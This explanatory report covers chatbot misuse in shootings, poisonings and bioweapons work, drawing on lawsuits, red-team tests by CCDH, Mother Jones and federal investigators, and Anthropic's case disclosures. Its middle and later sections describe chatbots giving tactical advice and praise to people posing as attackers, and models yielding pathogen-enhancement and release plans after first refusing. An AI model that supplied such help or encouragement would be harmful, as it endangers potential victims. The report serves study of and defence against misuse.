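# Chatbot misuse for mass-casualty attacks and biological weapons: the problem of rare but severe outputs

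## What are uplift, mass-casualty misuse and rare severe outputs?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, and hundreds of millions of people use them for homework, computer code and medical worries. A very small share of users want help hurting others. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada raised the question of when a company should tell the police about a user.

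A mass-casualty attack is meant to kill or injure many people, and can range from a shooting to a deliberately caused epidemic. "Many" has no fixed threshold. A study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), counted only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, which would exclude most shootings. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the class to which developers apply their strictest misuse rules.

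Those rules are hard to write because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A virologist who develops a vaccine and a person who wants to start an epidemic need some of the same biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the problem this creates for governments, which want to limit harmful uses without blocking beneficial research. Companies face the same problem. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of hindering health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

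### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a chatbot, compared with what the same person could do with other available means such as web search. A chatbot's accurate explanation of how a poison acts on the body may look alarming without providing any uplift, because any toxicology textbook has the same explanation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the term's most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. That definition covers a doctor who diagnoses better with a chatbot as well as a poisoner who becomes more capable with one.

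How much uplift a chatbot gave depends on what it is compared with. Members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, reportedly asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for jumps and later used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl remarks that a reputable book on the subject would probably have helped them too. If he is right, the chatbot gave close to no uplift, even though it was used to prepare a real attack. But many people would never find the book, or would give up partway through. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risk, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information put together in reply to one question is very different from trying, and probably failing, to find the pieces yourself. The fair comparison is with what the person would have managed without the chatbot, which may be much less than published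 information would allow.

To put a number on uplift, researchers give a task to people who have a chatbot and to people who have only ordinary tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it),

so that U = 1 means no uplift and U = 5 means a fivefold improvement. Where people without AI cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The ratio is easy to read and also easy to misread. A person whose chance of success rises from 10 percent to 30 percent has U = 3. A person whose chance rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 has U = 10, and yet the first rise adds far more successful attempts. An infinite U may also mean only that the comparison group was small and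 nobody in it happened to succeed.

By this standard, an answer can look expert without providing uplift. Gupta and colleagues had people with a little scientific training write attack plans, some using a model and others using a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. By one of the study's measures, expert-quality instructions appeared across the weapon types, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

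Much also depends on the tools that the comparison group gets. The OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's rulebook for severe risks. A commentary on it, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the threshold at which a model counts as "High" risk in biology and chemistry: the model must give novices meaningful help towards known threats, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT. Web search now often comes with AI-written answers on top, so a new model could show large uplift over the tools of 2021 and very little over what a person can get this afternoon from a rival product. The older baseline captures what the whole technology has added, and the newer one captures what a single release adds. (The wording may not last: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported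 in August that the company was rewriting the framework.)

Uplift also depends on who receives it. Novice uplift goes to people without relevant training, and expert uplift to trained scientists or equipped groups. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its coming models might bring novice uplift, which Fortune (2025) explained as allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons. The "novices" in thresholds and trials are seldom complete beginners. OpenAI's threshold assumes a basic technical background, and Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course for every weapon type except nuclear. Whether novices or experts gain more from chatbots is still debated, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends starting from an explicit risk model, such as a lone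 actor with little skill and few resources, and defining uplift to fit it.

### Information, planning, troubleshooting and encouragement

Help from a chatbot can take several forms, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. The simplest form is information, such as a fact, an explanation or a summary of published material. The case for uplift is weakest here because the alternative is a search engine, though a reliable guide still has some value because the web is full of contradictory and misleading material.

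Planning help means ordering steps, choosing between options and noticing what a plan leaves out. Hands-on troubleshooting comes later, when a person describes a failed attempt and asks what went wrong. Unlike a web page, a chatbot can respond to that description. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) bases much of its argument on this difference, because a model might provide in real time some of the tacit knowledge that a novice lacks. Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction has finished.

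A chatbot that agrees with a user's grievances, or treats a violent plan as reasonable, may affect whether the user acts even if it teaches them nothing. Uplift in the strict sense covers ability but not willingness to act, so a trial that measures only uplift would miss the effect of this encouragement. This gap matters because Pearl finds that most of the sinister assistance alleged so far is general advice and encouragement.

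### Attacks that spread and attacks that do not

Guns and bombs harm only the people near them. A shooting requires little technical skill. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a lone man in his mid-thirties without particular expertise or access to resources. The main concern with shootings is therefore that a chatbot might help plan the attack or encourage the attacker. Bombs require more knowledge and can kill more people at once.

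Poisons, including toxins (poisons that living things produce), harm the people they reach but do not spread from one victim to the next. The skill involved varies greatly, from someone trying to poison a member of a household to an organised group making a nerve agent. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people.

Transmissible pathogens are viruses, bacteria and other agents of disease that pass from person to person. An attack with one could spread far beyond its first target, which is a main reason Anthropic gives for prioritising biology over weapons with more local effects. Scientists cited in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* stress that making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. Some biological weapons, such as anthrax,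 do not ordinarily pass between people. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

Fortunately, the attacks that could kill the most people are, very roughly, also the ones that take the most skill. Transformer points out that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in the biological and biomedical sciences, and almost none of them want to hurt anyone. The people who do want to are seldom virologists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that chatbots will give people who already have the motive the ability they lack. His fear is coherent, but whether it is correct depends on how much of that ability a chatbot's text can supply.

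### From intent to harm

A mass-casualty attack has four broad stages: planning, acquiring materials and equipment, producing the weapon, and delivering it to the victims. Some attacks skip a stage (a gunman usually buys the weapon ready-made). For chemical and biological weapons, Gupta and colleagues divide the process into smaller steps, add the attacker's need to stay safe and undetected, and ask specialists to estimate the chance of success at each step.

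A chatbot can help with only some stages of an attack. It can help directly with planning, explain parts of production and suggest ideas for delivery, but it cannot supply materials or do the lab work. Because an attack fails if any necessary stage fails, help with one stage matters only to the extent that the stage was holding the person back. Aum Shinrikyo produced its nerve agent but had trouble delivering it. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer that the group never worked out how and where to release it. Logistical advice might have solved that problem, but more help with chemistry would not have.

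Nobody knows with much confidence which stage is the bottleneck for biological weapons. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Anthropic argues that cheaper and more standardised biotechnology has lowered some of the material barriers. If so, attackers' lack of know-how is a larger part of the remaining protection than it used to be, and losing that protection would do more harm.

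### Two kinds of rarity

A rare severe output is an answer that a chatbot very seldom gives but that could contribute to very great harm. Such outputs are rare both because few users have violent intent and because few answers to a given request are dangerous. Developers train their models to refuse, and models get difficult science wrong. Chatbots compose their replies partly by chance, so a chatbot may refuse the same question many times and then answer it once.

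These two kinds of rarity have different causes, and one can change without the other. Better refusal training doesn't reduce the number of would-be attackers. A notorious massacre might inspire imitators and quickly double that number, even if the model stays the same.

A rate like "one in a million" means very little without its unit, which could be users, conversations or answers. An imaginary service with 100 million users, each having 20 conversations a month with five answers in each, would produce two billion conversations and ten billion answers a month. One in a million would then be 100 users, 2,000 conversations a month or 10,000 answers a month. Those 2,000 conversations might come from 2,000 people who each asked once, or from 20 people who each had 100 conversations.

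A rate of one in a million can also mean the probability that one particular dangerous request gets a dangerous answer, which is the reading that matters most to someone with bad intentions. If each try is independent, that person would have to send the request about 700,000 times to have an even chance of success. On this reading the chatbot almost never fails to refuse the request, whereas on the other reading the same rate means 10,000 failures a month.

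### Why average safety scores say little

Suppose that 100 users of the imaginary service are dangerous, that each sends 50 dangerous requests in a month, and that the model complies with every one. That would be 5,000 unsafe answers out of ten billion, or one in two million. The operator could truthfully report that 99.99995 percent of answers were safe, even though the safeguards had failed on every dangerous request.

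Developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a larger share of dangerous requests. This avoids the dilution, but the result is still an average. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, it scores 99 percent whether the ten failures were rude jokes or serious help with a pathogen. Vaccaro and colleagues add that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may not mean that the risk has fallen. They also argue that studies of misuse should examine the worst case, a determined bad actor, whereas studies of ordinary AI assistance measure the average gain for typical users.

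Expected harm is the usual way to compare frequent small harms with rare large ones:

expected harm = frequency × severity.

A thousand incidents a year that each kill one person come to 1,000 expected deaths a year. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people has the same expected toll. The small incidents would show up in any year's statistics, but 99 decades out of 100 would pass without the large event, so a quiet decade is very weak evidence that the risk is absent. For a chatbot, only the increase in frequency caused by its uplift (or its encouragement) counts.

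For an event that has never happened, though, the frequency in the formula is partly a guess, and multiplying it by a million deaths gives a large number that is still partly a guess. Anthropic places AI-assisted biological attacks among low-probability, high-impact scenarios, and acknowledges that its staff disagree about the size of the risk and even about whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

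Because severe cases are so rare, companies also use automatic detectors to look for them. Four terms help describe how well these detectors work. The base rate is the share of all users or conversations that are dangerous. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually dangerous. For a detector with a given recall and false-positive rate, precision falls as the base rate falls.

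## Have chatbots helped people plan shootings, bombings and stabbings?

People have used chatbots while preparing real attacks and have apparently got answers they could use. It is much harder to say whether those answers changed what happened. For most of the attacks, the public knows only that the attacker used a chatbot and roughly what for. The shooting at Florida State University is the best documented, because prosecutors have reviewed the chat logs and a reporter has obtained them.

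### Las Vegas, January 2025

In January 2025 a 37-year-old military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, killing only himself, according to Mother Jones. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that investigators' logs showed he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. The article doesn't describe ChatGPT's answers, so it is hard to judge how much the chatbot helped him. As a veteran he may have known some of this already, and he could have used a search engine for the rest. ChatGPT might have saved him a lot of time or made no difference.

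### Florida State University, April 2025

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, and wounded five or six other people (reports differ) at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there. He has pleaded not guilty, and his guilt and motives remain unproven. His trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*.

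There is less doubt that ChatGPT answered the gunman's practical questions. Court documents show that he exchanged more than 200 messages with it, some about the routine of the student union, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026). Chabba's family puts the number in the thousands. State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT gave him information about timing, location, weapons and media attention, according to Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Associated Press, 2026). Less than three minutes before he opened fire, ChatGPT advised him on operating his weapon, according to the logs that Mother Jones obtained.

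OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT had given factual responses that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity. OpenAI also says that in late April 2025, after the shooting, it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's, and that it gave the information to the police.

In the first part of his reply, Pusateri in effect claims that ChatGPT gave no uplift, and much of the record supports OpenAI on this point. A student could see for himself how busy a campus building was. According to the complaint described in EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), the guns came from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. His question about how his weapon worked, asked minutes before the shooting, is harder to dismiss. He may not have known the answer, and a quick reply might have spared him a delay or a failure, although a web search might have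 been nearly as quick.

The family's lawyers also argue in the complaint that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to suspect an imminent attack. The public availability of the facts does not rebut this argument. A librarian would be right to worry if an unhappy young man kept asking her for books about guns, crowds and famous massacres, even if every book was on the open shelves.

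Chabba's family also alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" the accused man's delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*, CNN). OpenAI denies this. According to Mother Jones, the logs show a lonely and suicidal man who believed that women hated him. This is evidence of his state of mind, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made it worse.

### The lawsuits and the Florida investigation

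Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 and widened it to a criminal probe two weeks later. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over claims that ChatGPT aided violence, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026) lists the civil suit's ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Much of the suit concerns matters other than the shooting, such as addiction and cognitive decline.

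On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards.

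Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, had sued in federal court in May, and a survivor followed in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company. On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too.

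A ruling on those requests would do little to establish whether ChatGPT changed the outcome. When an American court decides whether to dismiss a suit, it generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The criminal trial may reveal more. Ikner's lawyers want the state's evidence about OpenAI, including anything that might help him contest his guilt or get a lighter sentence. They have an obvious reason to make ChatGPT's influence look large, because he could be sentenced to death. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the opposite.

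### Finland, May 2025, and later cases

In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three female classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that he used generative AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack. Security Management, citing GNET's analysis, adds that he worked on the manifesto and the plan with a chatbot for months. Mother Jones says he allegedly used ChatGPT. These accounts by researchers and journalists do not reproduce the chatbot's answers.

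A knife attack takes very little technical knowledge, so it is hard to see how information from a chatbot could have been decisive. The months of drafting are more worrying, because somebody who spends that long putting his grievances into better prose may come to hold them more firmly, although he might have done the same without a chatbot.

GNET's later cases include a June 2025 arrest in New York. The Tumbler Ridge shooting followed in February 2026. Florida's complaint also cites the killing of two University of South Florida students in 2026. The suspect reportedly used ChatGPT while planning, and according to Engadget, a court filing suggests he received information about hiding bodies. Help with concealment is serious, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT made the killings possible.

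By May 2026, OpenAI faced at least ten lawsuits from families who alleged that people had harmed themselves or others after talking to ChatGPT. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) said that much of the research on AI and terrorism had dealt with propaganda and recruitment, and called for more attention to operational planning.

### Tests with pretended attackers

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty by playing the attacker. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, and CNN reporters posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots across 18 scenarios, according to *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings, set in the United States and the European Union. The prompts included clues to the user's motives, such as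 racist remarks or antisemitic ideas.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, while the other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more often than not. Security Management reports that Perplexity helped in 100 percent of responses and Meta AI in 97 percent, but Malwarebytes reverses the two figures. ChatGPT helped in 61 percent. Only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76 percent of responses. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

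The percentages measure how often the chatbots were willing to help, not whether their help made an attack easier to carry out. Some of it was information that a school might well publish on its own website, and the study had no comparison group using a search engine. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, says the chatbots should have refused the requests immediately and completely. That is a reasonable standard when a child is hinting at murder, whether or not the information is public.

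Several companies responded that they had improved their safeguards since the tests, according to a news report reposted as *use gun or beat crap out of him ai* (2026). That response questions whether the results are still current but does not challenge the researchers' methods. Later evidence is only partly reassuring. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid.

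Claude's good result in one test is compatible with its failure in the other. Suppose that a chatbot refuses 60 percent of dangerous requests, each independently. The chance that it refuses five in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so a user who asks five questions has about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals are not independent, since a chatbot that has refused one request may be more likely to refuse the next, but it can still refuse most requests and give most attackers at least one answer.

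Mother Jones ran a much smaller test in April 2026 and published it in May. A reporter who has investigated mass shootings for 14 years pretended to prepare for one, without saying outright that he meant to commit murder. ChatGPT resisted his first attempt. In a later conversation of about 20 minutes, it gave him extensive tactical advice and a good deal of praise before it began refusing again. OpenAI declined to answer his questions about the test, but said that it had a zero-tolerance policy on such use and had already strengthened its safeguards. The test shows that the safeguards could fail badly a year after the Florida shooting, though one conversation is not enough to estimate how often they fail. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

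### Does encouragement matter more than information?

The reporter showed the whole exchange to an expert in threat assessment, which involves trying to identify potential attackers and steer them away from violence. The expert, who spoke anonymously, was troubled more by the lack of pushback than by any particular fact. He said that young mass shooters in particular are often deeply ambivalent about killing others and themselves, and that someone who asks what is wrong and urges them to tell an adult can sometimes reach the part of them that doesn't want to do it. He found essentially nothing in ChatGPT's replies that addressed this ambivalence.

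Other mental-health and law-enforcement specialists told Mother Jones that a troubled person can move from violent thoughts towards action far more easily with a chatbot than through ordinary internet use. They described high-risk cases in which a chatbot's flattery and tactical advice had fed a person's delusions and sped up the planning. In each case, someone intervened before any violence occurred.

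Encouragement could matter more for shootings than for, say, biological weapons. Where the ability to attack is already common, willingness is the main limit on the number of attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people with violent fantasies acts on them, and that 80 percent of those who act hurt somebody. Perfect information could raise the 80 percent to 100 percent at most, which would increase the number of harmful attacks by a quarter. Encouragement that led one more person in 10,000 to act would double the number of harmful attacks. This calculation leaves out the possibility that information could also make each attack deadlier.

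The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is still weak. The cases are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them, and the specialists gave no count of similar people who did not use a chatbot. The chatbots gave both advice and flattery, so it is hard to tell which had the effect. The intent to commit violence may also have led to the long conversations, since a person already set on violence has more reason to spend hours talking about it. Violent people also found approval in online forums long before chatbots existed.

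If encouragement can push people towards violence, discouragement might hold some of them back. Claude's replies in the CCDH test show that a chatbot can produce suitable discouragement, often with the number of a crisis line. The test couldn't show whether such replies would work on a real person, because researchers were posing as the 13-year-old boys. The anonymous expert saw no evidence that today's chatbots can respond adequately to someone in that state.

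### The users who did nothing

The real cases described above became public because someone carried out an attack. Nobody has published a count of the users who said similar things to a chatbot and then did nothing, so these cases cannot show how often such conversations are followed by an attack.

If 100,000 people told a chatbot that they wanted to carry out a shooting and two later did, the chatbot's effect would depend on how many similar people would have attacked without one. If the answer is two in 100,000, the chatbot made no difference. If it is one, the chatbot doubled the risk, and if it is four, the chatbot halved it. Reporters would find the same two attackers and the same horrifying logs in every case. People whom the chatbot had talked out of violence would not make the news.

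A few users have discussed attacks with chatbots and are not known to have carried them out. One was a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT imagining an attack on his school and asked for tactical information, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mother Jones summarises. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the company knows of no violence that he has committed since. Had he attacked, the same conversations would probably now be evidence in a lawsuit. One case does not show whether he was typical, and attackers are so rare among users that identifying them beforehand is even harder.

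The growing number of cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, by OpenAI's count. As that number grows, more attackers will leave chat logs behind even if chatbots have no effect on violence, just as most attackers now leave search histories. The known cases are also an undercount, since some attackers must have used chatbots without anyone finding out. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation has ordered the release of the shooter's logs. The logs may make it much clearer what ChatGPT told one attacker, but they don't allow a comparison with people who had the same conversations and did not attack anyone.

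## What have people asked chatbots about poisons and pathogens?

Companies, testers and reporters have collected alarming chatbot conversations about poisons and pathogens, but most are not linked to an attack. In shooting cases, investigators start with the attack and then look for chat logs.

People have asked chatbots how to make poisons and biological weapons, and the chatbots have sometimes answered. Specialists have judged some of those answers accurate. There is little evidence that anyone has acted on such an answer, and the main example is an alleged plot in India that no court has yet tried. Nobody has publicly traced a mass poisoning or an epidemic to a chatbot's help.

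### The requests to ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal reported the best-known requests in an investigation that CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July 2026. Pearl lists the Journal's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Such people are well placed to know what users typed, but some of the central claims rest on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", and outsiders cannot check them.

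OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons. That makes the finding somewhat less frightening, since most poisoners presumably target one person.

"Hundreds" of people is also a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. If there were 500, that is about one for every 1.8 million people who use ChatGPT in a week. The true share could be much higher, since the count includes only the people somebody noticed. The period is uncertain too, because Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder counts them from that summer onwards, which could mean a whole year. CybersecAsia says that the requests surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT that summer. A more capable model may have attracted more dangerous users, but OpenAI may also have started looking harder for them.

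The biggest gap in the evidence is what these people wanted. Pearl notes that the investigation strongly implies, but does not fully spell out, that the requests came from real ChatGPT users rather than OpenAI staff running tests. Real users include crime novelists, students, worried parents and people who just want to see whether the chatbot will answer, and they can type the same words as a murderer. Claude, Gemini and Grok received similar requests, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, and CybersecAsia says it is unclear whether those reflected malice or attempts to test the systems.

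OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police, and American law did not require it to. The company says it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. Its response suggests that it thought these users had broken its rules but did not think any of them posed such a risk. A police visit might have established whether a user had bought anything or had a victim in mind. Once an account is banned, it provides no further information about its owner, who may have lost interest or opened an account somewhere else.

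### Answers that alarmed the experts

OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*. But some users got step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate", in the Journal's words.

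This is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but "some" could mean three answers or 100. It also provides little evidence about uplift, or about whether a student who understood every sentence would have had the tacit knowledge to carry out the instructions.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5, the model behind the upgrade, as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had already said in June that he expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach that level, Fortune reported. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn.

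The sequence doesn't prove that the lower rating was wrong, although it looks bad. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do for a novice, while problematic answers after release show that the safeguards let some requests through. Closer testing could have shown that the model was less useful to novices than OpenAI had feared, even if its safeguards sometimes failed. Or the company may have wanted fewer restrictions on a popular product. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because the published summaries of the investigation give no reason for the change. Business Today adds that the original label did not necessarily mean that GPT-5 could create a biological weapon.

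OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. A spokesperson also said the safeguards had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. That may well be true of the safeguards now, but most of the Journal's findings concern the past.

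In April 2026, the New York Times published conversations that give a better view of the chatbots' answers, because the people asking were known scientists and other specialists could read the results. AI companies sometimes hire outside experts to test their products for catastrophic risks, and some of these experts gave the Times more than a dozen conversations, including many with publicly available models. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reprints the full article.

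David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was testing an unreleased chatbot in the summer of 2025 when it explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment. It then described releasing the pathogen in a public transport system, with a plan for causing as many casualties as possible and avoiding capture. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He was especially disturbed that the chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company, which a confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming, added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

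Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared his conversations with chatbots from three companies. Gemini ranked animal diseases by the economic damage they could do. Claude proposed a new rodent toxin that Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt for use on people. ChatGPT first refused to model how biological material would spread through the air, on the grounds that the results would be too easy to misuse, but then modelled it. Another scientist, who asked for anonymity, got 8,000 words from Google's Deep Research tool on making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He found errors in the text but thought it could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

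The companies disagreed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act, and said that the company accepted some unnecessary refusals out of caution. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the ChatGPT example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Google said that its biologists had found Esvelt's Gemini conversations harmless and publicly available, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one about the pandemic virus. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

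Sanderford's distinction is good, but it helps the companies more with novices than with experts. A novice reading those 8,000 words would have no idea which parts were wrong, while a trained virologist would notice many of the errors and might well be able to use the rest. The newspaper showed the conversations to seven specialists, and several worried mainly about skilled users. Jens Kuhn, who has worked in a high-security laboratory, said that experienced attackers do not necessarily struggle to make a virus but do struggle to turn it into a weapon, and he thought the logistical advice could help them. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus and compared the job to putting a Swiss watch back together, but he too was concerned about experienced people.

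Experts who knew what to ask picked out a dozen or so alarming results, and nobody has published how many refusals they got. These conversations show that chatbots have given such answers and that well-informed people find some of them frightening, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would get one or how many people are trying.

### Five research projects at Anthropic

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five real cases in which people had used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. The company had read the conversations, but it withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

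The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape immunity. Biologists call this gain-of-function research, which means genetically changing an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. It linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

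Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's written results, which led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, so the scientists may still have received answers.

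Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently between people. A version that did would be extremely dangerous. The researcher worked at a seemingly credible institution, and judging from the data, the group probably had samples of the virus. Claude helped with planning, analysis and writing, but classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models. The company estimates that the weak models involved gave mostly clerical help.

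In the third case, Anthropic found an account that was reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The project's stated aim was to learn which genes let a virus in the smallpox family evade the immune system. The classifier did not stop it because the project focused on weakening the virus, although someone could use the same knowledge to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity.

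The last two researchers worked on toxins. One built an atlas of venom components and a system for designing new ones, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. The other redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Claude helped with most of this work. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these were trained scientists designing new compounds. Anthropic eventually banned both accounts, officially for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude rather than for the biology.

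### Weapons work or ordinary science?

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, but says the difficulty is that their work is dual-use. It adds that the scientists may not know what their work is for. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic does not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus in the first case into a weapon, but that he finds such research at a military institution concerning.

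Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the cases before publication, went much further, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

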